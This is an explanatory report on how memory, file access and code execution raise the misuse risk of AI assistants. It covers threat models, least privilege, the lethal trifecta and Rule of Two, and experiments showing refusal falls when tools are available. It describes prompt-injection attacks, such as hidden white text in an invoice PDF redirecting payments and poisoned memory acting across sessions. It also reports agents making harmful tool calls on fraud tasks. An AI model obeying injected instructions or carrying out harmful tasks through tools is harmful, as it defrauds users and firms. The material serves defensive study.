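# How memory, file access and code execution raise the misuse risk of language models, and how limiting them by user reduces it

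## What a capability grant is and who can misuse it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot are systems that companies have built around such models. The surrounding software, or harness, gives the model its instructions, passes it the user's words and carries out some of the actions specified in the model's output. Two systems with the same model can differ greatly in what they can do, because one harness may only display the model's text while the other also opens files and starts programs based on it.

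A capability grant is a function that a provider, an administrator or a user switches on for a model. Memory, file access and code execution are the main examples, and a longer context window works in a similar way. Companies add these functions to make an assistant more useful, but they may also help with misuse. Misuse is the use of an AI system to cause harm, either by its own user or by an outsider who takes control of what it does. AI companies and their customers now have to decide, for hundreds of millions of accounts, how much each grant adds to that risk and whether withholding grants from some users removes the added risk.

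### One request and five versions of an assistant

Suppose the bookkeeper of a small joinery firm asks an assistant to reconcile the month's invoices by matching each supplier's bill with a payment on the bank statement and listing anything that does not match.

If the model can only write text, the bookkeeper copies figures into the chat and the model replies with a list of likely mismatches. It may also write a spreadsheet formula or a short program. The bookkeeper has to do everything else, including checking whether the formula is right.

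A longer context window lets the bookkeeper paste in more text, but the model still produces only text. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens, or word pieces. A small window might hold a few dozen invoices, while a large one can hold the whole year's, along with the bank statements and the emails to suppliers, so the model can spot a delivery that a timber merchant billed twice, in March and September.

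Persistent memory carries information from one conversation to the next. The harness stores notes outside the model and puts them back into its context in later sessions, so in April the assistant can still use a fact it learned earlier, such as that one supplier trades under two names. Memory takes up room in the context window rather than enlarging it because, as Microsoft explains for Copilot, saved memories "become part of the context" that the assistant uses to generate a response. The stored notes can outlast the conversation they came from. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, deleting a conversation does not remove the memory entries it produced. Memory can also draw on more than what the user typed. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists stored files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources, so a stranger's email could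 in principle contribute to it.

With file access, the bookkeeper no longer has to copy and paste. The assistant opens the invoice folder, reads the files and writes its results into the ledger. This saves the bookkeeper an hour, but the bookkeeper no longer selects each line the model receives. The assistant can also read the payroll if it is in the same folder, and any mistakes it makes may end up in the ledger.

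Code execution means that the system runs the code a model writes. A text-only model can write a good matching program, but somebody has to install it, run it, read the error message and come back for a correction. With code execution, the system does all this itself, and the user gets what Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter* calls "a finished answer instead of a snippet to run yourself". People who could not have run the snippet gain the most. This is convenient for the joinery firm, but it may also supply the missing skill to someone who wants to do harm and cannot program.

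### The tool-call loop

File access and code execution both depend on tool calls, which are structured requests that the model writes and the surrounding software carries out. In LLM's *Tools*, a manual page for a program that runs language models from the command line, the process has five steps. For the invoices they would go like this:

1. The harness sends the model the bookkeeper's request together with a list of available tools, giving the name, description and parameters of each.
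2. The model outputs a request to use one of them, for instance to read the file of March invoices.
3. The harness runs that tool.
4. The harness prompts the model a second time and includes the contents of the file.
5. The model uses the contents to produce its next output, which may be an answer or another tool call.

An agent is a model that runs in this loop, reading each result and continuing until the job is finished. Every action passes through step 3, so the model never opens a file itself. Ordinary software at that step can block the action, record it or ask a person first, and a block there works no matter what text the model produces.

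Capabilities are sometimes granted together. When a developer adds the code execution tool to a request to Claude, Anthropic also supplies shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and file operations. Because products often bundle code execution with file access, it can be hard to tell how much risk code execution adds by itself.

### Who switches a grant on

The provider decides whether a function exists and whether it starts on or off. In an organisation, an administrator can then limit which functions members can use. OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes how administrators can allow memory for some roles and not others. They can do the same for Work, OpenAI's agent for research and analysis, with separate permissions for running it on the member's computer and in the cloud. OpenAI advises organisations to set a default role for most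 members and create custom roles for specialised functions. The joinery firm could let its bookkeeper run an agent and give its receptionist only chat.

The last party is the user, who can usually turn a function off, connect a folder or an email account, and approve individual actions. A user cannot normally overrule an administrator. According to Anthropic, when an organisation's owner turns off Claude's memory, members cannot turn it back on, but the owner cannot force it on for a particular member. Microsoft also prevents users from enabling Copilot's memory once an administrator has disabled the setting that controls it.

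### The account holder and the outsider

Misuse can start with the account holder. A fraudster with an ordinary subscription could give an assistant a folder of stolen invoices and ask for convincing copies with a different bank account number. Every grant would then be working as designed while helping the fraudster.

Misuse can also start with an outsider who has no account and steers someone else's system. One way is prompt injection, in which the outsider places instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. A dishonest supplier might send the joinery firm a PDF invoice with a line of white text on a white background, telling the assistant to change a competitor's payment details. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* warns that hidden instructions in a file or website can lead Claude to download and run untrusted code, or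 to read sensitive data from a connected source and send it to a third party. The other way is to infect the bookkeeper's computer and operate the assistant with all the grants the bookkeeper has. Companies have reported misuse by both account holders and outsiders.

According to LLM's documentation, data theft by prompt injection requires three things: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. Reconciling invoices always involves the first two, because the ledger is private and the invoices come from other people, but it can be done without the third.

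Limiting functions by user mainly addresses misuse by the account holder. Someone with harmful aims keeps them from one task to the next and can describe any task as harmless. Requiring the user's approval before each action doesn't stop them either, since they will approve it. A provider can stop them by withholding the function altogether, or by releasing it only after checking who they are and what they want it for, which is called verified access.

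Such checks do little to stop prompt injection, because the account holder is honest. The bookkeeper would pass any identity check, and the white text would still reach the model. The risk then depends on how much the assistant can access while it reads that PDF. Anthropic makes the same point about leaks, saying that injected instructions can expose only the data Claude has access to in that conversation. Approval requests also become useful again, since an honest user has a reason to refuse.

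OpenAI's settings include both sorts of limit. For connected apps, app access controls who in an organisation may use an app, and app permissions control when ChatGPT asks before using it. Codex, OpenAI's agent for working with code and files, has two layers of limits on a task. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes them as the sandbox, an enclosed environment that fixes what the agent is technically able to do, and the approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask.

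The division is only approximate. If a provider withholds code execution from most accounts, outsiders have fewer useful accounts to hijack. A sandbox on the provider's servers limits what a hostile account holder can do, as well as what an injected instruction can cause. An outsider who controls the bookkeeper's whole computer may be able to change any setting that the bookkeeper could change. In that case, limits on the task protect the firm only if the bookkeeper cannot change them.

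Providers train their models to decline harmful requests, and the refusal rate is the share of such requests that a model declines. If researchers submit 200 harmful requests and the model declines 150, its refusal rate is 75 per cent. The rate measures a model's willingness to attempt a harmful task, not its ability, since it may accept the task and then fail. The rate is also a better guide to misuse by a hostile account holder than by an outsider, whose instruction reaches the model inside an honest person's request.

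Least privilege is the rule that a program or person should have only the permissions the current task needs, so that if something goes wrong, the damage is limited to what those permissions cover. For the invoices, that would mean permission to read one folder and the bank statement and to write one new spreadsheet, with no access to the payroll or the internet. OpenAI's *Permissions* applies the rule to Codex through named profiles. Each profile sets what commands may read or write and which network destinations they may contact. The stated aim is to give the agent "enough access for the current task".

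### What is on by default in late 2026

In September 2025, Claude users had to turn on these functions themselves. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Claude's memory was off by default, and Anthropic's *Claude can now create and edit files* told users to enable file creation under a menu of experimental features. By late 2026, Anthropic had memory, code execution and file creation on by default for its Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans. Code execution and file creation came with enough network access to install software packages from approved sources.

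The other large assistants have mostly made the same choice about memory. Microsoft's Copilot saves memories by default. Google turned on Gemini's use of past chats by default when it brought the feature to Britain, according to its announcement *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. The evidence for ChatGPT is weaker and older. OpenAI's help page explains the memory controls without giving a default for personal accounts, but the technology site BGR reported in 2025 that saved memories were on everywhere except the European Union.

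Code execution is harder to compare because not every company has a separate setting for it. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* describes the assistant writing and running Python on uploaded spreadsheets, which is what the bookkeeper needs, and mentions no setting that the user must turn on first. That environment cannot make outside web requests. Codex, which OpenAI includes in every ChatGPT plan, can also work with folders and programs on the user's own computer. OpenAI automatically applies a sandbox in Codex's default permissions mode. The cloud version works offline by default once it has installed the software it needs.

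Gemini can execute code on a remote computer when a user assigns it a task. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, this requires a setting that saves the user's activity, which Google turns on by default for adults. Microsoft 365 Copilot also writes and runs Python. Microsoft does not say whether this function is on by default, but it does say that each session runs in a fresh virtual machine with no traffic in or out, which the system destroys afterwards.

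Users more often have to turn on access to their own files and accounts. Gemini on a Mac can edit local files only in folders the user has connected, and when Google offered paying subscribers in the United States a connection to Gmail, Drive and Photos, they had to opt in. Such connections can get around other restrictions. Anthropic warns that even if an organisation switches off network access for Claude's sandbox, information can still travel through any service the organisation has linked by the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting assistants to outside tools.

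Default settings vary more for organisations. Memory is generally on by default for members of organisations that joined Claude on or after 31 October 2026, but members of organisations that joined earlier have to turn it on themselves. Code execution is on by default for Claude's Team plan and for new Enterprise customers. Network access is off by default for Enterprise. For Team, Anthropic describes it on the same help page both as off by default and as limited to package sources, so an administrator would have to check the actual setting. OpenAI keeps event-triggered tasks off by default in ChatGPT Enterprise. But according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, its add-in for Microsoft Word became available by default on 1 October 2026, so administrators who had already chosen their settings had another decision to make.

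Companies generally turn on functions that run inside their own sandboxes by default, and ask before letting an assistant into the user's files, accounts or network. This is a sensible defense against outsiders, but it does much less to stop a hostile account holder. The defaults vary with plan, age, region and employer, so a fraudster with a free personal account gets the same ones as a bookkeeper would with that kind of account.

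## Threat models: how a grant could enlarge harm

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what they want and what steps they could take to get it. Security engineers write one to decide where to put protections before an attack happens. A threat model for capability grants has to explain why a fraudster with a folder of stolen invoices would gain more from an assistant with memory, file access and code execution than from one that only writes text. It also has to cover the outsider who hijacks the bookkeeper's assistant.

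### Five routes from a grant to harm

A grant can replace skill that the user lacks. Suppose the fraudster wants 300 altered invoices, each with the right supplier's logo and a new bank account number. With a text-only model, the fraud may end at the first error message the fraudster cannot understand, whereas an agent with code execution corrects its own program and continues. File access lets the agent work through the whole folder, and a longer context window helps it keep track of a long job. Once the work is automatic, the fraudster can try fifty firms with little more effort than one.

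Grants also give the model access to more data. Code execution adds to what file access and memory expose, because a program can open anything in the environment where it runs. A longer context window lets the model compare more of this material at once. This access helps outsiders most, because they don't already have the data. A fraudster who already has stolen invoices still benefits if the model can search ten thousand stolen emails for the one that mentions a payment due on Friday.

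With persistent memory, an assistant can carry a plan from one session to the next. It can recall which firms a fraudster has approached and which excuses worked, and the fraudster can spread the job over many sessions that each look harmless. An agent that can write files can do much the same by keeping notes in a folder, so switching off memory only partly prevents this.

A grant might also weaken refusal. A developer may have trained the model to decline harmful requests mainly in conversation, where the whole request is visible at once. In a tool-call loop, the same job becomes a series of ordinary steps, such as opening a PDF, replacing a number and saving the file. A long context can surround a harmful request with hundreds of pages of routine material. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) cites research in which agents were more prone to unsafe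 behaviour than the models they were built on. All four grants could weaken refusal in this way, but the effect depends heavily on how the developer trained the model. Only experiments on refusal can show whether it occurs in a given system.

Finally, outsiders get more places to insert instructions. Each file the assistant opens is one such place, and a larger context window fits more files. Code execution adds downloaded packages and the output of other people's programs. Memory makes a successful attack last longer. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) models attacks on memory in which an agent reads hostile content once, stores it, and acts on it in later sessions, after the original text has left the context window.

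### A simple expression for expected harm

These routes can be put into one expression:

expected harm = attempts × chance the model does not refuse × chance it completes the task × severity

The chance of completion applies only to requests the model has accepted. Severity is the damage from one success, such as the money a firm loses. Each route raises at least one of the four terms.

| Route | Grants that open it | Term it mainly raises |
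|---|---|---|
| Work done without the user's skill | Code execution, files, longer context | Completion, and attempts once the work is automatic |
| More data within reach | Files, memory, code execution, longer context | Severity |
| Plans that survive between sessions | Memory, files | Completion |
| Weaker refusal | Possibly all four | Chance the model does not refuse |
| More places to insert instructions | Files, longer context, memory, code execution | Attempts by outsiders |

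The following numbers are invented. Suppose a text-only model accepts 5 per cent of fraudulent requests and completes 10 per cent of those it accepts. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or once in 200 tries. If the same model with tools accepts 40 per cent and completes 50 per cent of those, the probability is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, or once in five tries, which is forty times the text-only rate.

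Weaker refusal multiplies expected harm by eight and better completion multiplies it by five, for a fortyfold increase. If the tools had left refusal unchanged, the increase would have been only fivefold. If they tripled the loss from each success on top of both effects, the increase would be 120-fold.

Now suppose that ten malicious users make one attempt each. The expected number of successes depends on how many of them hold the grant:

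| Malicious users with the grant | Calculation | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.2 + 9 × 0.005 | 0.245 |
| 5 | 5 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.005 | 1.025 |
| 10 | 10 × 0.2 | 2.0 |

Every malicious user who obtains the grant adds 0.195 expected successes, and withholding it from honest users does not reduce the total. If a provider withheld code execution from nine in ten honest customers but all ten fraudsters kept it, the harm would not fall. Giving the grant to half of all accounts at random would let in about five of the ten fraudsters and roughly halve the harm. A scheme for choosing users must be good at telling fraudsters from honest customers to do better than that. The calculation also assumes that malicious users without the grant give up after one attempt, but they might try forty times, lie on an application form, or steal the account of someone who has the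 grant.

For attacks by outsiders, "attempts" means hostile documents that reach an assistant able to do the damage, and "does not refuse" means that the model follows the instructions hidden in them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a dishonest supplier sends 100 firms the same invoice containing hidden instructions, and that one attempt in twenty succeeds if the assistant can change payment details. If all 100 assistants have that permission, the supplier can expect five successes. If only the 20 firms that need the permission have it switched on, the supplier can expect one. Removing unused permissions from honest users therefore reduces the harm without anyone having to work out who is malicious.

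### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The case for removing unused permissions is about fifty years old. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for multi-user computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One was least privilege, which Saltzer had published in an earlier form the year before. It limited the damage from an accident or error and left fewer programs to audit if someone misused a privilege. They compared it to the military rule of "need-to-know".

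Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, applies to how a provider chooses its permitted users. A system should start from no access and grant permission for a reason, instead of starting from full access and listing exceptions. Mistakes then tend to be harmless and easy to notice. If a provider wrongly leaves the bookkeeper off a list of approved users, the bookkeeper will complain, whereas a fraudster missing from a list of banned users will keep quiet.

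Least privilege does not prevent every abuse of a privilege that someone needs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had given the compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, permission to write to files in its own directory so that it could keep a statistics file there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

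Hardy argued that the code for writing debugging output had been correct and became unsafe only when the staff added the new permission. To foresee the danger, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The compiler acted with both the user's authority and its own, and had no way to specify which one applied to a particular action. Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with unforgeable tickets, each of which identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. Computer scientists call such a ticket a capability, which is different from a capability grant. The user could not then have directed debugging output to the billing file, because the user would not have had a ticket for it.

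An assistant that reads a supplier's invoice is in a similar position, because it has the bookkeeper's permissions but is reading a stranger's text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". The news site The Record adds in its report on this advice that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not work for language models. Tickets can control which files the assistant may open, but they cannot make it separate the bookkeeper's instructions from the supplier's text, because the model receives both as one sequence of tokens. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the centre's conclusion that developers should reduce the risk and its impact instead of hoping for a complete fix. A language model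 may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Least privilege is also harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that the developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can fix its permissions in advance, whereas an agent's task becomes known only when the user describes it. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs only to open that page and write in the comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires different permissions. Clearing the agent's context would be safe but would lose useful information. If the context is kept, any hostile text in it could influence the choice of new permissions.

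The same paper analyses 11 real attacks on agents and lists least privilege among the violated principles for only some of them. It lists failures to control where information flowed far more often. Narrower permissions would probably have limited the damage from more of these attacks than they would have prevented.

### Turning the principle into a list of restrictions

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, applied similar thinking to AI companies. They wanted companies to be able to respond quickly if a model turned out to be dangerous after release, without having to shut it down for everyone. Their list of restrictions includes several that correspond to capability grants:

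- smaller context windows, which reduce how much earlier information the model can take into account
- session resets after a certain number of prompts or outputs, for a similar purpose
- limits on autonomy, for example allowing a model to answer questions but not to carry out tasks
- limits on tools, including web browsing and connections to other software
- allowlists, which give chosen users more access than everyone else

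They suggest combining these. A company might let outside auditors fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose), while other users can use the model but not fine-tune it.

One grant can undo a restriction on another. For example, a session reset clears the context window, but if persistent memory is on, the harness can restore the main points in the next session. A company that resets sessions to interrupt long plans would therefore have to limit memory too.

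O'Brien and colleagues also give a hypothetical case in which allowlisting fails. A company finds that attackers are getting dangerous information from its model and considers restricting it to approved customers. It decides against this because the attackers have another capable model and could use it to break into the approved accounts. An allowlist keeps malicious people out only as long as the honest members can protect their accounts.

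The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, by Khoo and colleagues at Singapore's government technology agency and a Singapore university, lists the risks of an agent's individual functions and the controls for each risk. For code execution, it lists poor code and vulnerable or malicious code, and the controls include running the agent's code in an isolated environment with network access blocked by default. For files and data, the risks are accidental deletion, overloaded databases, exposure of sensitive information, and prompt injection through malicious files. Khoo and colleagues advise against giving an agent write access unless it strictly needs it. They class memory as a component of the agent rather than one of its capabilities. Its risks are poisoned entries and leaks from one context into another, and for both they recommend rules about what kinds of information the agent may store.

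They work through two imaginary agents. A research assistant that searches the web has 38 applicable risks, of which 10 are serious enough to require controls. A coding agent that can also run programs, manage files and change system settings has 48, of which 25 require controls. The comparison doesn't measure how much the extra functions add, because part of the gap comes from the stricter standard the imaginary company applied to the coding agent. The printed register also contains only 46 risks, and two risks in such a register may differ a thousandfold in likelihood. The authors say the framework has not yet been evaluated empirically.

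The framework covers accidents and attacks by outsiders better than it covers fraud by the account holder. It lists three ways a system can fail: the agent performs badly, a malicious actor manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions. An assistant that forges invoices at its account holder's request does not clearly fit any of these, although the framework does include fraud among the possible harms.

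### Rules against combining grants

Assessing each function separately can miss risks that arise when an agent has several of them. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes one such combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He warns users never to let one agent meet all three conditions for data theft that LLM's documentation also lists: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The third is easy to overlook, because an agent can send out stolen information by putting it in the web address of an image it loads or a link the user clicks.

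One connector can supply all three conditions. Willison's example is GitHub's official connector for AI assistants, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private repositories, and publish proposed code changes. An administrator who approves functions one at a time might see the connector as a single grant.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from stealing data to taking harmful actions. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

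- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

If a job needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it. At the joinery firm, an assistant that reads suppliers' invoices and writes to the ledger, but cannot send anything out, would pass Willison's test. Under Meta's rule it would need the bookkeeper's approval, because writing to the ledger is a change. Meta's rule is better here, since the white text in the PDF could redirect a payment without any data leaving the firm.

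Willison reviewed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) and later added an objection to Meta's diagram, which marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the power to change things as "safe". An agent with both can do harm even without access to private data. He also noted that an exception for this combination would make the rule less simple. Meta itself says that following the rule is not sufficient protection and that the rule supplements least privilege without replacing it.

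Persistent memory causes a further difficulty because Meta's rule applies to one session at a time. On Monday the assistant might read invoices and the ledger with no power to act. On Tuesday it might have access to the ledger and email but no outside documents. Both sessions comply with the rule, but if a hostile instruction from one of Monday's invoices has entered memory, Tuesday's session has all three properties. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) centres its threat model on this crossing between sessions. An administrator could treat memory as an untrustworthy input whenever earlier sessions have read outside material, but this would lead to many more approval requests.

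Neither rule restrains a hostile account holder. Meta explicitly leaves out "attacker uplift", the extra ability a system gives someone who wants to do harm. The fraudster can obey the Rule of Two and still produce 300 forged invoices.

### The substitution objection

A provider can withhold code execution from such a person, but a skilled fraudster may not need it. If the model writes a working program and the fraudster knows how to run it, running it without the model's help adds a few minutes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skilled user completes 45 per cent of accepted tasks with a text-only model and 50 per cent with tools. If the refusal rate is the same in both cases, withholding the tools reduces that user's successes by only a tenth. Some unskilled users could also learn to run programs themselves, since a text-only model can explain how to install a program and what an error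 message means.

A programmer can also build a harness that carries out the model's tool calls. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that sells access to its model through an API, which lets other people's software use the model. When the company raises the number of prompts allowed per hour, users build working agents, and some use them for political destabilisation and the theft of trade secrets. Restricting tools in the company's chat product would not have prevented this, because the agents ran through the API. The company then restores the hourly limit for everyone except approved customers whose work is critical to safety. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open-source models, which people can run on their own computers.

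Some grants are easier for a user to replace than others. Memory is the easiest, because the user can keep notes and paste them into the next conversation. File access mostly saves an account holder time, though that matters when there are ten thousand emails to search. A larger context window is harder to replace. The user can split the material and ask for summaries, but the model will miss connections between details that the summaries leave out.

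The objection is much weaker when the attacker is an outsider. A dishonest supplier may be an expert programmer with excellent tools and still have no access to the joinery firm's ledger. The supplier needs the bookkeeper's assistant for its access. If the assistant loses permission to change payment details, the supplier cannot replace that permission with its own tools.

So withholding functions from account holders should work best against people who are malicious, unskilled and unwilling to look elsewhere. The size of that group, and how much a grant helps it, cannot be worked out from a threat model. The invented figures above gave a fortyfold increase. If tools instead left acceptance at 5 per cent and raised completion only from 10 to 12 per cent, success per attempt would rise by one fifth, from 0.005 to 0.006, and restricting access would hardly be worth the inconvenience to honest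 users. All five routes are compatible with either result. Deciding which result is closer to the truth requires experiments that give the same model the same harmful tasks with and without the grant, and count how often it refuses and how often it succeeds.

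## Experiments on refusal when tools are available

In paired experiments, researchers test whether tools weaken refusal by giving a model each harmful request twice, once in an ordinary chat and once with tools it can call. For the fraudster with stolen invoices, they would ask the model to replace the suppliers' bank details, first in chat and then with a tool that opens and saves files. If the model declines 90 of 100 such requests in chat and 60 of 100 with tools, its refusal rate is 30 percentage points lower with tools, and it accepts four times as many requests.

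The versions of a request used with and without tools are never quite equivalent. A model without tools cannot change an invoice, so asking it to do so in chat is odd. Researchers can keep the wording and accept the oddity, or rewrite the request so that a written answer would satisfy it, but then the new wording may explain part of the difference in refusals. They also need one test for a refusal in prose and another for a refusal to make a tool call.

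### AgentHarm and the first comparison with chat

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) provides 110 explicitly malicious tasks for agents, which later researchers have reused. The tasks cover 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and each requires at least two tools. In one, the user asks the agent to find a passport forger on the dark web and order a passport by email. The tools are small programs that imitate real ones by returning a prepared web page or pretending to send the email. Hand-written rules check whether the agent called the right tools with the right details, and a second language model judges whether the agent refused.

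Several leading models of 2024 accepted many of these tasks without adversarial prompting. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1 per cent, GPT-4o 48.9 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.2 per cent. Adding a short instruction to refuse malicious or illegal activity raised GPT-4o's refusal rate to 82.6 per cent. An adversarial prompt designed for chatbots and lightly adapted for agents cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate to 16.7 per cent. On the tasks it then accepted, Claude scored about as well as it did on harmless ones.

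To compare agents with chat, Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote the tasks so that a written answer would be enough. GPT-4o refused 72.7 per cent of the chat versions and 50.0 per cent of the agent versions. Three Claude models also refused more often in chat, but only by about seven percentage points. The published percentages fit a sample of 44 requests, although the paper reports 76 tasks, so a seven-point difference would be only about three requests. The researchers suggested that developers had concentrated their refusal training on chat and that it sometimes failed to carry over to agents.

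*SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) used working test websites, including a forum and an online shop, instead of imitation tools. GPT-4o completed 34.7 per cent of the 250 harmful tasks. The results show that web agents would do harmful work, but not how much the tools contributed, because the study paired each harmful task with a harmless one instead of a chat version.

### Framing, visible tools and the instruction to act

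An agent usually differs from a chatbot in several ways at once. It has different standing instructions, a list of tools and a command to use them. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated these differences. At KU Leuven, a Belgian university, they gave AgentHarm tasks to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, under five conditions:

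1. **Chat.** The model has no tools, and the prompt asks for an answer in plain prose.
2. **Agent framing.** The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, describes an autonomous assistant that should act through tools. There are still no tools.
3. **Tools visible.** The model receives a list of tools, including those the harmful task needs, but the prompt still asks for prose. The system prompt does not urge it to make calls.
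4. **Tools visible, calls encouraged.** This is the same, except that the system prompt does urge tool calls.
5. **Told to act.** An instruction to carry out the task with the tools replaces the request for prose.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Chat | Agent framing | Tools visible | Calls encouraged | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
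| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

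Agent framing alone had little effect on refusal, though two models refused about eight points more with it. Refusal fell in all eight models once the tools were visible, and fell further when the prompt told them to act. The total fall ranged from 15.5 points for Gemma-4-12B to 84.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B. In the tool conditions, a model counted as complying if it called a function that the harmful task required. Some models therefore made harmful calls when the prompt asked only for prose. A provider that wants chat-level refusal from such a model would have to remove the tools from the model's list, because asking it not to use them is not enough.

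Refusal rates in chat were a poor predictor of refusal rates with tools. Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b both refused more than 96 per cent of requests in chat, but when told to act, one refused 29.5 per cent and the other 79.4 per cent.

Expected harm depends more on the number of accepted requests than on the percentage-point fall in refusals. Ministral-3-8B accepted twice as many requests when told to act as it did in chat (54.6 per cent against 27.5), and Llama-3.1-8B accepted fifteen times as many. For gpt-oss-20b, acceptance rose about a hundredfold, from 0.2 to 20.6 per cent, although its fall in refusals was one of the smallest in percentage points. That ratio is unreliable because the model accepted so few requests in chat. Still, the eightfold increase in the threat model's invented figures, from 5 to 40 per cent, is well within the range of these results.

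Part of the fall may come from the chat condition, where the high refusal rates probably reflect some general reluctance to respond to requests for action as well as recognition of harm. The models refused between 23 and 61 per cent of the harmless counterparts in chat, even though Rodríguez and colleagues did not count a reply as a refusal if the model only pointed out that it had no tools. The scoring also differed, since a language model judged the chat replies while a program looked for tool calls. The program would miss harmful prose written without a tool call, which would make refusal with tools look higher than it was.

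Llama-3.1-8B, whose refusal rate fell the most, also had the least stable result. The main experiment scored a single response to each request. When the agents worked through the tasks over several turns, Llama-3.1-8B refused 31.6 per cent of them, compared with 7.5 per cent when single responses to the same tasks were scored. Across the eight models, the two methods differed by only about six percentage points on average, and neither gave consistently higher refusal rates.

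The list of tools included functions for sending email, deleting files, transferring funds and executing code. Because these were all present together, the experiment measures their combined effect and cannot show whether code execution weakens refusal more than file access does.

### What happens to requests refused in chat

A fall in the average rate does not show what happens to any particular request. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, took the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat and counted how many led to an unsafe tool call in a matched version with tools:

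divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools ÷ all requests refused in chat

They wrote 384 groups of matched harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. A program checked each tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as asking for protected data or leaving out a required approval. They tested five models:

| Model | Refused in chat (%) | Of those, unsafe call with tools (%) |
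|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 51.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0 | 22.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3 | 13.2 |
| Command R7B | 66.7 | 9.8 |

Command R7B called a tool on only 11 per cent of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools on only 40 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 83 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B, so it may seem safer mainly because it used tools less often overall.

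Safety reminders in the system prompt reduced the divergence in all five models, from 25 to 3 per cent in Gemma-3-27B but only from 63 to 39 per cent in Qwen3-14B. The tool prompts also named specific tools, which the chat prompts did not mention, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of having tools from that of the wording. The KU Leuven experiment is stronger on this point because it kept the original request and changed only the instructions around it.

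### Why refusal weakens

A model might refuse less with tools because it no longer detects that a request is harmful, or because it detects the harm and complies anyway. To tell these apart, Rodríguez and colleagues examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, which gave a direction in the space of activations. Projecting a new request's activations onto this direction gives a harm score, which is higher when the request resembles the harmful examples.

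The harm score still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when tools were present. Its direction was calculated from chat alone, but a randomly chosen harmful request in the tool condition scored higher than a harmless one 76 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The change of format had therefore not removed the information that a request was harmful.

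The models acted on that information differently in chat than with tools. In chat, they refused most harmful requests, even those with low harm scores, whereas with tools they mostly complied until the score passed a threshold and mostly refused above it. Among the third of harmful requests with the lowest scores, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat, and the gap was smaller among the most harmful third. If this pattern holds for other tasks, the danger is greatest with requests that resemble ordinary work, such as changing the bank account number on an invoice.

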